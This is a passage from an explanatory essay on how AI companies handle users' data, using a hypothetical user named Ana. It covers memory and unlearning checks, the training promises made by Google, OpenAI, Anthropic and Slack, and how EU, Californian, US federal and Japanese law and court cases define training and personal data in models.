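An auditor with access to the company's database can search it for Ana's sentence, but Ana can see only what the product shows her. ChatGPT may list the sources of a personalised answer below the response, but OpenAI warns that the list may not show everything that shaped it. Asking the assistant isn't a good check either, because it can fail to answer even when the information remains. In one memory system that Zhang and colleagues tested, deleting the stated secret cut the assistant's success at answering questions about it from over 90 per cent to about 60 per cent. The surviving records still supported the answer in nearly every case.

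Silence is even weaker evidence that a trained model has forgotten something. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that a provider could make a model appear to have forgotten information without changing the model. For example, the company could add a filter that blocked questions about Ana, and she would get the same refusals whether or not the information was gone.

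A better check compares the model with one trained without the data. *Deletion You Can Check* (2026) uses such retrained models as the reference for testing deletion after fine-tuning, but only to validate the audit, so the company doesn't have to retrain for every request. The audit also needs a set of unseen records to show how the model should now respond to the deleted ones. If Ana's messages are much more unusual than the records in that set, the audit could miss data that remains or report traces of data that is gone. The GDPR gives people a right to erasure in specified circumstances, but it doesn't define how to test a trained model for what remains. Whether a model is itself personal data is a separate legal question.

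Proof of deletion can also create a privacy problem. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) tested eleven unlearning methods and found none that met all four of its requirements: forgetting the data, keeping the model useful, hiding whose data had been in the training set, and giving the user evidence of deletion. The last two conflict because a visible sign that the model has unlearned Ana's medical chat also reveals that the chat was in the training set. The paper proposes showing that sign only to auditors with internal access and suppressing it in the model's public answers. This approach came close to meeting all four requirements, but Ana would have to trust the auditor.

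### Models with removable parts

Developers can make deletion easier by keeping contributed data in a separate part of the model from the start. A personal adapter does this for one user. If Ana wants to remove only the data about her illness, the company can train a new adapter on the rest of her history, which is far less work than retraining the shared model.

*FlexOlmo* (2025) applies the idea to organisations that want to contribute data to a shared model without handing it over. It uses a mixture of experts, a design in which a router sends each piece of text to some of the model's specialised sub-networks. Each contributor trains an expert on its own data, and the developers combine the experts without any joint training. They can later leave out a contributor's expert without retraining the others. Because the other experts never trained on that contributor's data, this removes the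 data's influence from the model's answers without the uncertainty of unlearning.

Excluding an expert removes whatever it added to the model's performance. In tests on 31 tasks, combining a general expert trained on public data with experts from other data owners improved performance by 41 per cent on average. If removing all the contributed experts reversed that gain, performance would fall by 29 per cent, for example from 141 to 100. Removing one of several experts should usually reduce performance less, with the greatest loss in the subjects it covered. The design also makes the model large. The biggest version has 37 billion parameters, of which it uses 20 billion at a time.

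If an expert is trained only on one hospital's records, the hospital can withdraw its data by having that expert removed. This would be less useful to Ana if her conversations shared an expert with those of a million other users, because the company would have to drop the whole expert or retrain it without her data. If the company divided those users among a hundred smaller experts, it would need to retrain on only about a hundredth of the data for each deletion. But if the results of Wei and colleagues carry over to such experts, the one trained on Ana's messages would be more likely to memorise them, because they would make up a hundred times as large a share of its training data.

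## What do companies promise when they say they do not train on user data?

A company can't reliably remove information about Ana's illness from a shared model, so a promise to keep it out of the training data protects her better than a promise to delete it later. Most large AI companies make some promise not to train on user data, but each promise covers certain data, models and uses, and has exceptions.

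In *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet*, for example, Google says it doesn't use data from Workspace, which includes Gmail and Docs, to train or improve the generative models behind Gemini, Search and other systems outside Workspace "without permission". The promise doesn't cover tools inside Workspace, such as the spam filter and the spelling checker, which Google may improve with anonymised or aggregated records of what users accept, reject or report. It also doesn't cover data that people with personal accounts choose to share with the Gemini app, which falls under other terms that allow training.

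### A letter from the clinic

In January 2026, Google launched Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets Gemini draw on a user's email and photos. Josh Woodward, the Google vice president responsible for the Gemini app, wrote that Gemini "doesn't train directly on your Gmail inbox or Google Photos library". He said the company trains on "limited info", such as prompts and responses, after filtering or obfuscating personal data. As an example, he described needing his minivan's number plate at a tyre shop and asking Gemini, which found it in a photo. He said Google doesn't train its systems to learn the number, but to understand that they can find one when a user asks.

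Google's help page *About personalization with Connected Apps* gives a longer list of the data used for training. To answer a question, Gemini may use "summaries, excerpts, generated media, and inferences" from the user's emails, files and photos. Google trains generative models on those summaries, excerpts, media and inferences, and on information about how its models produced the answer. It describes the same practice in almost the same words for AI Mode in Google Search.

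Suppose Ana's clinic has emailed her: "Your potassium was high. Please stay under 2,000 mg a day until your renal appointment on the 14th." She has connected Gmail to Gemini and asks it what to cook this week.

1. The letter is in her inbox. Google doesn't train generative models directly on it.
2. Gemini finds the letter and takes a summary or an excerpt from it. Google may train on that text. When an email is brief or particularly relevant, the "summary" may be the whole email, and this one is both.
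3. Gemini infers that Ana has kidney disease, which the letter never states. Google may train on the inference.
4. Gemini suggests a stew and mentions the limit of 2,000 mg. Google may train on her question, the answer and the record of how Gemini arrived at it.
5. Google saves the conversation in Ana's Gemini activity, by default for 18 months. Human reviewers read a subset of conversations and suggest better answers, which Google uses to improve its models. It keeps reviewed conversations for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account.

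Google's promise is accurate because the word "directly" limits it to the first step. But the text in the second step can be identical to the text in the first, so the promise doesn't guarantee that the clinic's sentence stays out of the training data. It does limit the quantity, because an inbox may hold twenty years of mail and the letters that Gemini never uses stay out of this process.

How much of Ana's illness would remain in the training data depends on the filtering. Google says that before it trains on these conversations, it takes steps to reduce the personal information in them or applies techniques such as differential privacy, except when it is dealing with abuse or harm. A number plate is a good candidate for filtering because software can recognise it easily and it is of no use to a model serving other people. The potassium limit is harder to filter because it is sensitive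 but also makes the answer a good example of advice for a kidney patient. Removing it would also remove most of what the model could learn.

Differential privacy takes a different approach and limits how much any one person's data can affect the result. In the standard definition, a training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set S of possible results,

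P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

The number ε sets the strength of the guarantee. If ε is 0.1, including Ana's data can make any outcome at most about 1.11 times as likely as it would have been without her. If ε is 10, the limit is about 22,000 times, which guarantees her very little, although the actual effect may be much smaller. Google's help page gives no value for ε. It also presents differential privacy as an alternative to reducing personal information, so Ana can't tell whether her conversation would get this protection.

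Woodward's distinction between learning a number and learning to find one is plausible, and Engram's results with notes support it. But if a number plate is still in the sample answer, ordinary fine-tuning also trains the model to predict the plate's characters, unless the developer excludes them from the loss.

### Getting the feature without the training

Ana can't use Personal Intelligence without letting Google train on her chats, because the feature requires Keep Activity, the setting that permits training. Temporary chats aren't used for training, but Gemini doesn't personalise them.

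She could ask inside Gmail instead. Gmail has its own Gemini, which can also use her mail to answer questions, and Google says it doesn't use this content to train or improve generative models. So Ana could ask Gemini the same question about the same letter in two browser tabs, and Google would be free to train on one exchange but not the other. Few users are likely to guess this, since both assistants are called Gemini.

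Google advises people who object not to connect an app containing personal or confidential information they wouldn't want it to use for training. Almost every inbox contains such information. If Ana later changes her mind, disconnecting Gmail or deleting the letter doesn't remove the excerpt from her Gemini activity, where Google may still train on it. She also has to delete the conversation, and even then Google can still use a copy that reviewers have already seen.

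Moving to Gemini from another assistant can have a similar effect. Google saves imported memories and chats in the user's activity and may train on them. If Ana had opted out of training at ChatGPT and then brought her profile to Gemini with Keep Activity on, Google could train on information she had told OpenAI not to train on. Even with Keep Activity off, the exception for feedback applies, and Google's privacy notice states that Gemini's settings don't control whether Google processes chats to create anonymised data for improving its services.

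### The dispute over Gmail's smart features

On 19 November 2025, two months before Google launched Personal Intelligence, the technology video maker Dave Jones wrote that Gmail had "automatically OPTED IN" its users to letting it train AI models on their private messages and attachments. PPC Land's *Gmail denies changing AI data settings amid user privacy backlash* (2025) put the audience for his claim at 7.9 million. The security company Malwarebytes published a similar warning, with instructions for opting out.

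The setting they objected to controls Gmail's "smart features", such as sorting mail into categories and suggesting text. According to the settings menu, as reported by TechSpot (2025), people who turned these features on agreed to let Google use their information to personalise their experience. Jones and Malwarebytes took this to mean that Google was training on users' messages.

Gmail replied on 21 November that it had changed nobody's settings and that the features had existed for years. It added, in a post that BGR reproduced in *Google Does Not Read Your Gmail To Train Gemini AI Models* (2025), "We do not use your Gmail content to train our Gemini AI model." The next day Malwarebytes corrected its article, *Gmail can read your emails and attachments to power “smart features”* (2025). The article now opens with the company's admission that it contributed to "a perfect storm of misunderstanding",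 which it attributes partly to Google's vague wording. The correction missed the instructions further down, which still tell readers to change both settings "or AI training may continue".

Google had the better case on training, because its critics had relied on menu wording that was about personalisation. It is less clear whether Google had turned the features on without asking. Malwarebytes noted that Google's help page described them as off by default, but some users reported finding them on.

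Google's denial has since become incomplete too. It lacked the word "directly", which Personal Intelligence has made necessary for anyone who connects Gmail to the Gemini app. When the claim spread again in 2026, partly through the television investor Lori Greiner, PC Gamer's *Google isn't scanning your Gmail to train Gemini* repeated that Google was not scraping inboxes for training, but also quoted the help text about summaries and excerpts.

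On 11 November 2025, two users filed a proposed class action against Google in federal court in San Jose. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that they accused Google of "secretly" turning Gemini on for everyone in Gmail, Chat and Meet that October, after previously letting people choose. They objected to Gemini having access to their communications, which could be unlawful even if Google never trained a model on them.

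Judge Noel Wise dismissed the case, *Thele v. Google*, on 7 July 2026. Wen (2026), a lawyer writing on the blog Inside Class Actions, explains that the plaintiffs had described what Gemini could do with their data but had not identified anything it had accessed. The court therefore found no concrete harm, which federal courts require to hear a claim. It also refused to consider an order against future access, partly because the plaintiffs could remove the risk by turning the feature off. The court allowed them to amend their complaint, and MLex's *Gmail users files amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026) reported on 18 August that they had done so.

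According to Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026), Wise wrote that the plaintiffs had not seen Gemini using their data, for example through targeted advertisements, personalised suggestions or other changes in their services. This reasoning would cause difficulties for someone who suspected a company of secretly training on their data. Ana could notice a saved memory when she got low-potassium recipes she hadn't asked for, but she would probably notice nothing if a company added her letter to the training data for a shared model.

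### ChatGPT's separate switches

OpenAI trains on conversations from individual ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out. The setting, called "Improve the model for everyone", is under Data controls, while OpenAI puts the memory settings under Personalization. The two work independently:

| | Training on | Training off |
|---|---|---|
| **Memory on** | Ana's diet can shape her own answers and future models | It can shape only her own answers |
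| **Memory off** | It can shape future models, but ChatGPT won't remember it for her | It affects only the current conversation |

People who turn memory off for privacy may end up in the bottom left cell. They lose the benefits of ChatGPT's memory, and OpenAI can still train on what they write.

Saved memories can also become training data. When the training setting is on, OpenAI may use them, as well as chats, to improve its models, according to OpenAI's *Your year with ChatGPT*. OpenAI had already disclosed this when it first announced memory in 2024. Saving the note "has kidney disease" changes no weights, but OpenAI can later include the note in its training data.

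OpenAI's wording, "content you have shared with ChatGPT, including chats and saved memories", fits the older memory system better than the new one. Ana shared her request for recipes, but she didn't write the prose profile that ChatGPT now composes in the background, and the profile isn't a saved memory in the original sense. On a narrow reading, the wording doesn't cover the profile. It is safer to assume that it does, since the list isn't exhaustive and the profile consists largely of things the user shared.

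Opting out applies to new conversations, and the exception for rated answers remains. A separate setting controls whether OpenAI may train on the full environment in which Codex, its programming agent, works. Changing the ChatGPT setting doesn't affect it. For a single conversation, Ana can use a Temporary Chat, which neither uses nor creates memories. OpenAI promises not to use such chats to improve its models "while they remain temporary", so the protection may end if she converts one into an ordinary chat.

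### Claude and raw content

In August 2025 Anthropic began asking users of its consumer plans whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until 8 October to accept the new terms and decide. After that date they had to choose before they could continue using Claude, though they could refuse training and could change the setting later. Anthropic keeps the data for five years if the user agrees and for 30 days otherwise.

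The new terms applied to "new or resumed" chats, and Anthropic says the material it may use includes the entire related conversation. If Ana had told Claude about her kidneys in 2024 and returned to that chat in 2026 to ask about dessert, the old message would apparently become available for training along with the new one, provided she had agreed to training.

When users allow training, Anthropic still excludes "raw content" from connectors, as it does when they rate a chat. Connectors are the links through which Claude reads services such as Google Drive. If Ana has allowed training and keeps the clinic's letter in Drive, Anthropic does not train on the letter itself unless she copies it into the chat.

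It is less clear whether Anthropic may train on Claude's reply when Claude reads the letter through the connector and answers, "Your clinic wants you to stay under 2,000 mg of potassium." The reply is part of the conversation and isn't raw content, so the most natural reading is that Anthropic may train on it. In that case, "raw" limits Anthropic's promise much as "directly" limits Google's. Google at least states that it trains on excerpts and inferences, whereas Anthropic's page doesn't mention them. Anthropic also lists data collected through Claude for Chrome, which works in the user's web browser, as material for training. The exclusion for connectors might therefore not help Ana if Claude read the same letter on the clinic's website.

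Anthropic does not use incognito chats with Claude to improve its models, even when the user has allowed training. The exception for chats flagged for safety review applies regardless of the user's training setting.

### Comparing the promises

| Personal accounts | Does the company train on chats? | What can enter from memory or connected apps? | What does the main setting leave out? |
|---|---|---|---|
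| Gemini | Yes, when Keep Activity is on | Summaries, excerpts and inferences; imported memories | Rated chats; anonymised data |
| ChatGPT | Yes, unless the user opts out | Saved memories | Rated chats; full Codex environments |
| Claude | If the user allows it | Connector content copied into the chat, and probably Claude's own summaries of it | Rated chats; chats flagged for safety |

The companies also use two verbs with different meanings, "train" and "improve". Scoring an unreleased model on Ana's conversation helps improve the product without training anything. OpenAI promises people who opt out that it won't use new conversations "to train our models", which on a literal reading would still permit such a test. Anthropic's promise not to use incognito chats "to improve Claude" seems to rule it out. The companies may not intend this difference, and OpenAI's setting has "improve" in its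 name, but users can't tell from a promise not to "train" on their conversations whether the company will use them for testing.

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compares the privacy policies of six American developers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, using a coding scheme based mainly on California's consumer privacy law. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, some appeared to keep chats indefinitely, and four appeared to include children's chats. The policies often lacked essential information, so many of the findings describe only what companies appear to do. Companies may also use less data than their policies permit. "Default" covers different arrangements, since a setting that stays on until someone finds it gives users less of a say than a question they have to answer before continuing.

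### Business accounts and Slack

Organisations get stronger promises. OpenAI doesn't train on inputs or outputs from its business products or API unless the customer opts in. Anthropic's 2025 change didn't apply to Claude for Work, its government and education products or its API, including when customers reach Claude through Amazon or Google. Google has not offered Personal Intelligence to work or school accounts.

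If Ana asks about lunch on her employer's ChatGPT account, OpenAI doesn't train on her question by default, while on her personal account she has to find the setting to opt out. The difference comes from the employer's contract, and the same model may answer her in both cases. OpenAI also makes this promise to the employer, which can choose to share data with OpenAI. Similarly, if she uses a recipe app built on OpenAI's programming interface, OpenAI doesn't train on what the app sends by default, but the app's own terms determine what its developer may do with her messages.

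Business customers can still be surprised, as users of the workplace messaging service Slack were in May 2024. Slack's privacy principles stated that its systems analysed customer data, including messages and files, to develop "AI/ML models". Slack included customers by default, and individual employees couldn't opt out because someone in charge of the organisation's account had to email the request. When the passage spread online, many readers concluded that Slack was feeding private messages to a chatbot.

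Slack answered that the passage referred to conventional machine learning, such as models that recommend channels and emoji or rank search results. Its generative product ran on language models from other companies, and Slack said it didn't train those models on customer data. It then rewrote the principles to make the distinction clearer.

A model that ranks search results poses less risk of exposure because it doesn't write sentences, so it can't recite a colleague's message as a chatbot might. But fitting a ranking model to customer data is still training under the weights test, and Slack's customers had not actively agreed to it. Slack's reply addressed the fear that a language model would repeat their messages. Some customers objected to Slack developing any model with their data without first getting their agreement, and the clearer wording didn't resolve their objection because they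 still had to opt out.

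## How do laws define training, and when does the definition decide a case?

When Slack and its customers disagreed about training in May 2024, neither side could cite a legal definition of it. Later that year, the European Union and California each put one into a statute. The two definitions lead to different answers about Ana's data. Many other rules don't define training, and cases under them depend on what a company does, or could do, with her information.

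### The European definition

The EU's AI Act defines training data as data used to train an AI system "through fitting its learnable parameters". Learnable parameters are weights, so this is the weights test in legal form. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, lists three other kinds of data beside it:

- Validation data serves to evaluate a trained system and to tune its "non-learnable parameters", the settings that developers choose rather than fit.
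- Testing data serves for an independent check before the system goes on the market.
- Input data is whatever a system receives, or acquires directly, and bases its output on.

Ana's message about her kidneys is input data while the assistant answers it. The saved note becomes input data whenever the application adds it to a new context. The definition also covers retrieval, because it includes data that the system acquires itself. If Gemini finds the clinic's letter in Gmail and bases its answer on it, the letter is input data even though Ana didn't supply it in that conversation.

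The prose profile that ChatGPT keeps rewriting reaches the model as text, which the Act calls input. The profile could arguably also count as a learnable parameter, since software updates it from experience and later answers depend on it. Article 3 leaves some room for this reading because it doesn't define "parameter", but a court would need a good reason to classify the same text as both.

An adapter fitted to Ana's history is a much clearer case. Her history is training data even if nobody else uses the adapter, because the definition doesn't depend on who benefits. An adapter from a hypernetwork is harder to classify, because no algorithm fits anything to her words when the hypernetwork generates it. With test-time training, the same message would be both input data and training data, and nothing in the Act makes the two categories exclusive.

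The Act's definition of an AI system also covers systems that change during use. Under it, an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", which the Act's introductory text describes as a capacity for self-learning. A memory that changes Ana's recipes arguably fits this description without involving any training data. This is the closest the Act comes to the behaviour test, but it has little legal effect, because the word "may" means that an assistant that never adapts is also an AI system.

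The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, rewrote the definition of a safety component in Article 3 and added two definitions about company size. It did not change the definitions of AI systems, training data, validation data or input data, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, a copy that marks the changes.

### What the European definition decides

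The definition matters most for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks emergency patients by urgency. The Act sets quality standards for the data sets that developers use to train, validate and test these systems. If a company fine-tunes such a tool on a hospital's old records, the records are training data and have to meet those standards. If the company instead leaves the model as it is and puts the records in a search index, they are input data, and the hospital has a lighter duty to make sure that any input it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. The definition decides which duty applies, even though errors in the records could mislead the tool and pose a similar danger to patients either way.

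None of this binds anyone yet, because the July amendment postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An assistant that suggests recipes probably isn't high-risk anyway. The Act does require makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they train on. If a training run included Ana's transcript, that summary should cover it in very general terms, but it needn't mention her saved note.

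A company also can't use the definition as a defence in a privacy case. The amended Act states that it doesn't affect the GDPR or the ePrivacy Directive, the EU's law on confidential communications, apart from two provisions on special uses of data. So when Ana complains that a company kept a record of her illness without a legal basis, the company can't defend itself by arguing that the record isn't training data under the AI Act.

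One of those two provisions is new, and it depends on purpose. In exceptional cases, it lets companies use sensitive data, such as health information, but only to detect and correct bias in an AI system, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". Persistent memory works this way. If an assistant's notes led it to give worse advice to people with chronic illnesses, its maker could examine health data to find out why. The company would have to show that other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be enough, and delete the health data once it had corrected the bias.

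### California's broader definition

California's law on training data, AB 2013, is a disclosure law. According to AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), an unofficial copy of the statute, training a generative system "includes testing, validating, or fine tuning by the developer". The difference from Europe shows up in the middle of this table:

| What the company does with Ana's data | EU AI Act | AB 2013 |
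|---|---|---|
| Answers her message | Input data | Not training |
| Saves a note and adds it to later chats | Input data | Probably not training |
| Fits an adapter that only she uses | Training data | Training |
| Uses her chats to choose how many notes to retrieve | Validation data | Training |
| Scores an unreleased model on her chats | Testing data | Training |
| Fine-tunes the shared model on her chats | Training data | Training |

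Of the three tests, only the purpose test counted scoring an unreleased model as training. AB 2013 also counts it, because the law names that activity. The saved note is probably outside the law, since a note that serves one user's later chats doesn't resemble anything on the law's list. This isn't certain because the word "includes" leaves the list open.

The definition's breadth makes sense because the law only requires disclosure. A developer has to post a high-level summary of its data sets before releasing a system to Californians, and again before any update that materially changes how the system works. The summary has to include the data sets' sources, the approximate number of items, the period of collection and whether they contain personal information. If a legislature used the same definition to ban training on health conversations, a company couldn't use real questions to test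 whether its model gave kidney patients safe advice.

Under the law, a redesign as large as ChatGPT's new memory could count as a material change, which would require OpenAI to post new documentation. But the documentation covers the data used for training, so it wouldn't have to mention the memories. Fitting a personal adapter, by contrast, is fine-tuning, so on a literal reading a company might have to update its web page for every customer whose adapter changed the service materially. A court would probably try to avoid that result.

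Ana would learn little about herself from any of these summaries. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes an illustrator who wants to know whether the chatbot Grok was trained on one of her drawings. A summary may give her the source of a data set and a range of dates, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works. AB 2013's definition of training also applies only within the statute, so a court can't use it to determine what a company meant when it promised not to "train" on chats.

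The law is in force, but xAI, which makes Grok, sued to block it, arguing that the details of its data sets are trade secrets. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by a group that supports the law, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend enforcement during the case, finding that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win (PPC Land, 2026). xAI asked the federal appeals court to reverse him at a hearing on 18 November. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI.

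### Service providers in California

Suppose Ana uses a recipe app whose developer pays an AI company to answer questions. Under California's consumer privacy law, the AI company can be a "service provider", which handles personal information on the app's behalf under a written contract. The version of the California Privacy Protection Agency's rules in force since January allows a service provider to use this information internally "to build or improve the quality of the services", even if the contract doesn't mention it, as long as the provider doesn't use the information to perform services for someone else (CPPA, 2026).

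Judging by the regulator's example, this rule does not forbid training a model that other customers will use. A company that sends marketing emails for a shop may study how the shop's customers react to them, improve its service and offer the improved service to everyone, but it may not use the shop's mailing list to send emails for another business. By analogy, the AI company may learn from Ana's conversation how to handle questions about potassium and sell the better model to other apps, but it may not disclose her illness to a supermarket's chatbot.

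Service-provider contracts must also forbid the company from combining what it receives from one business with personal information from other sources, unless the rules expressly allow it. A memory that carried information about Ana from the recipe app to the supermarket would therefore be hard to justify, even though it changes no weights. Fine-tuning the shared model on her conversation could be lawful if it is reasonably necessary and proportionate. Fine-tuning would be the more serious use under the weights test, but under these rules the memory is the bigger problem because it uses information about her to serve another business.

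The mailing list analogy has a limit. If a fine-tuned model repeated Ana's details to the supermarket's customers, that would be close to passing on the list. Whether the training counts as improvement or disclosure would then depend on how much the model had memorised, which the regulations don't discuss.

California also gives people a right to limit the use of sensitive information, including health data, but a business needn't offer that right for certain purposes. These include improving a service it controls and short-term use that doesn't build a profile or "otherwise alter the consumer's experience outside the current interaction". The behaviour test also depends on whether an effect lasts beyond the current interaction. Answering Ana and then forgetting her fits the short-term exception, but saving a note for next week doesn't. The note may still qualify under a separate exception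 for services that an average consumer would reasonably expect. Someone who asks for a week of dinners may well expect the assistant to remember the diet, but is much less likely to expect it to mention her kidneys when she wants a restaurant for a work lunch.

### Children, patients and Japanese prompts

The US rule on children's online privacy separates serving a person from training more sharply than California does. It requires websites and apps to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) amended the rule in 2025 so that parents must be able to consent to collection without also consenting to disclosure to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. In its explanation of the rule, the FTC said that disclosure "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" is not integral.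 Companies had until April 2026 to comply with most of the amendments.

If Ana's ten-year-old son asks a children's cooking app for a dinner his mother can eat, the app may need to send his question to an outside AI company. Under the rule, that company isn't a third party if it only supports the app's own operations. If it also uses his messages to train its own models, it becomes a third party, and the app needs separate consent from Ana. This requirement concerns disclosure, so it wouldn't apply if the app's developer trained its own model on the same messages. Ana would then have to rely on the rule's general duties on notice, consent and deletion.

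Under American health privacy law, a clinic that lets a software company handle patients' records must sign an agreement with it, and the company may use the records only as the agreement permits or the law requires. The agreement can't permit a use that would be unlawful for the clinic itself, with narrow exceptions such as the company's own administration. Drafting Ana's diet letter is work for the clinic, but training a general chatbot on the letter is hard to describe as work for the clinic, so a company that wants to do so will usually need her authorisation or data that no longer identifies her.

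OpenAI signs such agreements with healthcare customers, but the agreements don't cover its improved memory, which is off by default for those customers. So a hospital could lawfully use ChatGPT to draft Ana's letter but break the rules by letting the improved memory keep a summary of it, even if OpenAI trained on neither. Staff who relied only on the assurance that OpenAI doesn't train on business data would miss this. The law also doesn't cover what Ana tells ChatGPT herself, because it applies to clinics, insurers and their contractors rather than to every company that learns of an illness.

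Japan's data protection regulator made a similar distinction in a June 2023 notice about generative AI. It warned businesses that they may break the law if they enter personal data into a prompt without the person's consent and the provider then handles the data for any purpose other than producing the response. It therefore advised them to check that the provider doesn't use the data for machine learning. If a dietitian in Osaka pastes Ana's blood results into a chatbot without her consent, whether the dietitian has broken the law can depend on what the chatbot's maker does with the results.

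The notice is harder to apply to memory. A note saved for the dietitian's next session is neither machine learning in the ordinary sense nor part of producing the present response. Under the wider wording, the dietitian would have to ask about memory as well as training. The regulator was mainly concerned with training, and in 2023 no major assistant had the kind of memory that would have forced it to choose between the wordings.

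### Wiretapping suits

Someone who phones a business may give personal information to an AI company without knowing the company exists. Callers in California have sued such companies under the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), a wiretapping law from 1967. A business can't eavesdrop on its own calls, but an outsider can if it listens without permission. The parties dispute whether an AI company that transcribes or answers calls is an outsider or merely a tool of the business, like a tape recorder.

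According to the law firm FBT Gibbons, federal courts in California have used two tests for what callers must allege about a company's use of their data. The extension test requires them to allege that the company actually used the data for its own purposes, while the capability test requires them to allege only that it could have.

The difference between being able to train on data and actually doing so mattered in *Ambriz v. Google*. Google sells businesses an AI service for call centres that can talk to callers or assist human agents. According to Top Class Actions (2025), people who had called companies such as Verizon, Hulu and Home Depot complained that Google had transcribed and analysed their calls without telling them it was involved. Google replied that it only supplied a tool and didn't train its AI model on the data. On 10 February 2025 the court let the case proceed because,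 under the capability test, the callers had adequately alleged that Google could use the calls to improve its models (Goodwin, 2025). In *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025), ZwillGen warned other vendors that the mere ability to use calls may be enough for such a case to proceed.

The court had to take the allegations as true at that stage, so it didn't find that Google had broken the law. It reasoned in part that reading a requirement of actual use into the whole section would be wrong. In practice, a caller cannot find out what happens to a recording on Google's servers, so requiring evidence of training at the outset would end most cases before the company had to disclose anything. But nearly every company that can read a call could in principle train on it. If the ability to train is enough, a vendor that refuses to train may be no better off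 at this stage than one that trains on everything.

Other courts have ruled similarly. Wilson Sonsini (2025) describes a woman who ordered a Domino's pizza by phone, believing she was talking to an employee. The call had gone to ConverseNow, an AI company that, she alleged, used recorded orders to improve its product. The court applied the capability test and let her claims proceed. In November 2025, another federal court refused to treat the call analytics company Invoca as an extension of its client, though it acknowledged that courts are split (Holland & Knight, 2026).

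Suppose Ana phones a restaurant, and an AI agent takes her order and hears why she can't have the potatoes. If the agent's maker stores a note for the restaurant so that the agent offers her rice next time, the maker has a good argument under the extension test that it is only a tool of the restaurant, like a notebook. That argument fails if the maker also trains its own models on the call. In a court that applies the capability test, Ana could sue in either case, and the maker would probably have to show that it couldn't use the call for its own purposes, even if it had promised not to.

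Newer suits rely on training even more openly. Bleicher and Landis (2026), in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*, describe a suit by a woman who called a Chipotle restaurant and reached a voice agent made by SoundHound. She cites SoundHound's privacy policy, which says it uses conversations to improve its services, as evidence that the company was acting for itself. A message told her the call would be recorded, but she argues that it didn't tell her an AI company would receive and use the call. A company that discloses training in its privacy policy may therefore give plaintiffs their best evidence, though hiding the practice would expose it to worse claims.

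Another suit concerns Granola, an app that takes notes on meetings without appearing as a participant. The complaint alleges that on some plans Granola uses anonymised meeting data to improve its models unless the customer opts out. If Ana mentions a hospital appointment to a colleague who is running Granola, only the colleague can opt out, because Ana has no account.

Plaintiffs still have to show that they suffered harm, and the case against Gemini in Gmail failed in July 2026 because its plaintiffs hadn't. Bleicher and Landis suggest that the woman who sued SoundHound made only state-law claims in order to stay in state court, where that requirement can be less strict. The law may also change. Law360's *Calif. Passes Bills To Limit Tracking Suits, Boost Privacy* reported that California's legislature had sent the governor a bill to stop private suits over website tracking under a key provision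 of the wiretapping law. Because the bill targets website tracking, it wouldn't obviously help a company that answers the phone.

### Does a trained model contain personal data?

Under the GDPR, Ana's rights to see, correct and erase information apply to personal data, which is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A note saved under her account that reads "has kidney disease" is personal data even if it is wrong, in which case she could ask the company to correct it. The same goes for a profile or an inference that the company stores under her name. Whether the weights of a shared model are personal data is disputed.

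Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that a language model's weights don't contain personal data. A language model breaks text into tokens, and its weights record statistical relations among these fragments. In the authority's view, neither the fragments nor the relations refer to any particular person, and a model that produces a correct statement about someone has assembled it anew. The authority concludes that storing a model isn't processing personal data, and that nobody can demand access to the weights or erasure from them. Under this reading, people keep their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs, and developers still have to follow the law when they train a model. But unlawful training alone doesn't make it unlawful for someone else to use the finished model.

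The European Data Protection Board, in which the EU's national authorities sit together, rejected any general answer of this kind in its Opinion 28/2024 that December. A developer that trained a model on personal data can't simply assume that the model is anonymous. It has to show that two things are very unlikely, taking into account all the means that someone might reasonably use:

- that anyone could extract personal data about the people in the training set from the model itself
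- that anyone could obtain such data by asking the model questions, whether on purpose or by accident

Hamburg and the Board disagree largely because Hamburg looked at the form in which a model stores what it has learned, while the Board looked at what people can get out of it. The Board has the better argument. A compressed copy of Ana's medical record doesn't contain readable sentences either, but nobody would call it anonymous, since ordinary software can restore the record. Moraes and Bianchi likewise point out in *A deep dive into Europe's approach on personal data processing* that a model can store personal information, or reveal it in its answers, without being designed to. Hamburg's view is more persuasive for a fact that appeared once among trillions of words and that no known method can recover, but the Board's test would probably treat that fact the same way.

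A drawback of the Board's approach is that nobody can tell a model's legal status just from what kind of thing it is. That status depends on how well the model resists extraction, which differs between models and can change when researchers invent a better attack. If Ana's conversation went into a small fine-tuning set, where memorisation is more likely, the resulting model might contain personal data even though the original model did not.

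In September 2025, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that data stripped of names isn't necessarily personal data for everyone who holds it, because one holder may be able to identify the people and another may not. The case concerned comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank, not AI. If courts extend the reasoning to models, the same weights could be personal data for the developer, who still has the training set, but not for a firm that only downloads them.

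Copyright courts have also disagreed on a version of this question. In November 2025 a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, which simple prompts could retrieve almost word for word. A week earlier the High Court in London had held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it, because it didn't store them. Copyright and data protection have different aims, but the two results fit the Board's approach quite well, because the Munich court had the recovered lyrics as evidence.

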